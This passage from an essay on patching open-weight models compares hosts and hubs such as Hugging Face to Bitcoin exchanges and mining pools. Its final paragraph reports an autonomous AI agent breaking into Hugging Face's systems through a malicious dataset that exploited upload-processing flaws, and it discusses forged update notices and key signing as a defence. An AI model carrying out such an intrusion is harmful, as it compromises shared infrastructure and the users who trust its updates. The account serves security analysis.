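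Hosts have even more direct control over which version their customers use. If a host replaces Heron with a repaired version, every customer who hasn't asked to stay on a particular version gets the repair without doing anything. Plenty of people use open models this way. OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models and hosts, handles enough traffic to give a rough picture. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, but that ranking doesn't show how many separate hosts would have to install a patch.

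This objection is largely correct for users who rent Heron or are about to download it. A handful of companies could protect them faster than Bitcoin's developers could reach all node owners. Hugging Face could also put a warning on every model with Heron's tag and make the repaired version the default. Its power is more like a cryptocurrency exchange's than a mining pool's, because it influences which version people treat as official.

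Users can also leave a hub, much as miners abandon a pool whose choices they dislike. When Civitai banned models of real people, its users took the files to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed every model without safeguards, people could move them to another hub or share them directly. A warning that protects users gives them no reason to leave, so a hub can probably do far more about a flaw like Heron's than about models that people value because they don't refuse requests.

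A center can also be compromised. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Gil (2026) reported in *Hugging Face* that the attack started with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the site processes uploads, which let the attacker run code on one of its servers. An intruder who controlled the hub's update notices could send a harmful "fix" to the people who act on warnings quickly. Heron's developer could reduce that risk by signing the repaired files with a key kept outside the hub, so that users' software could reject a forgery even if the hub offered it.
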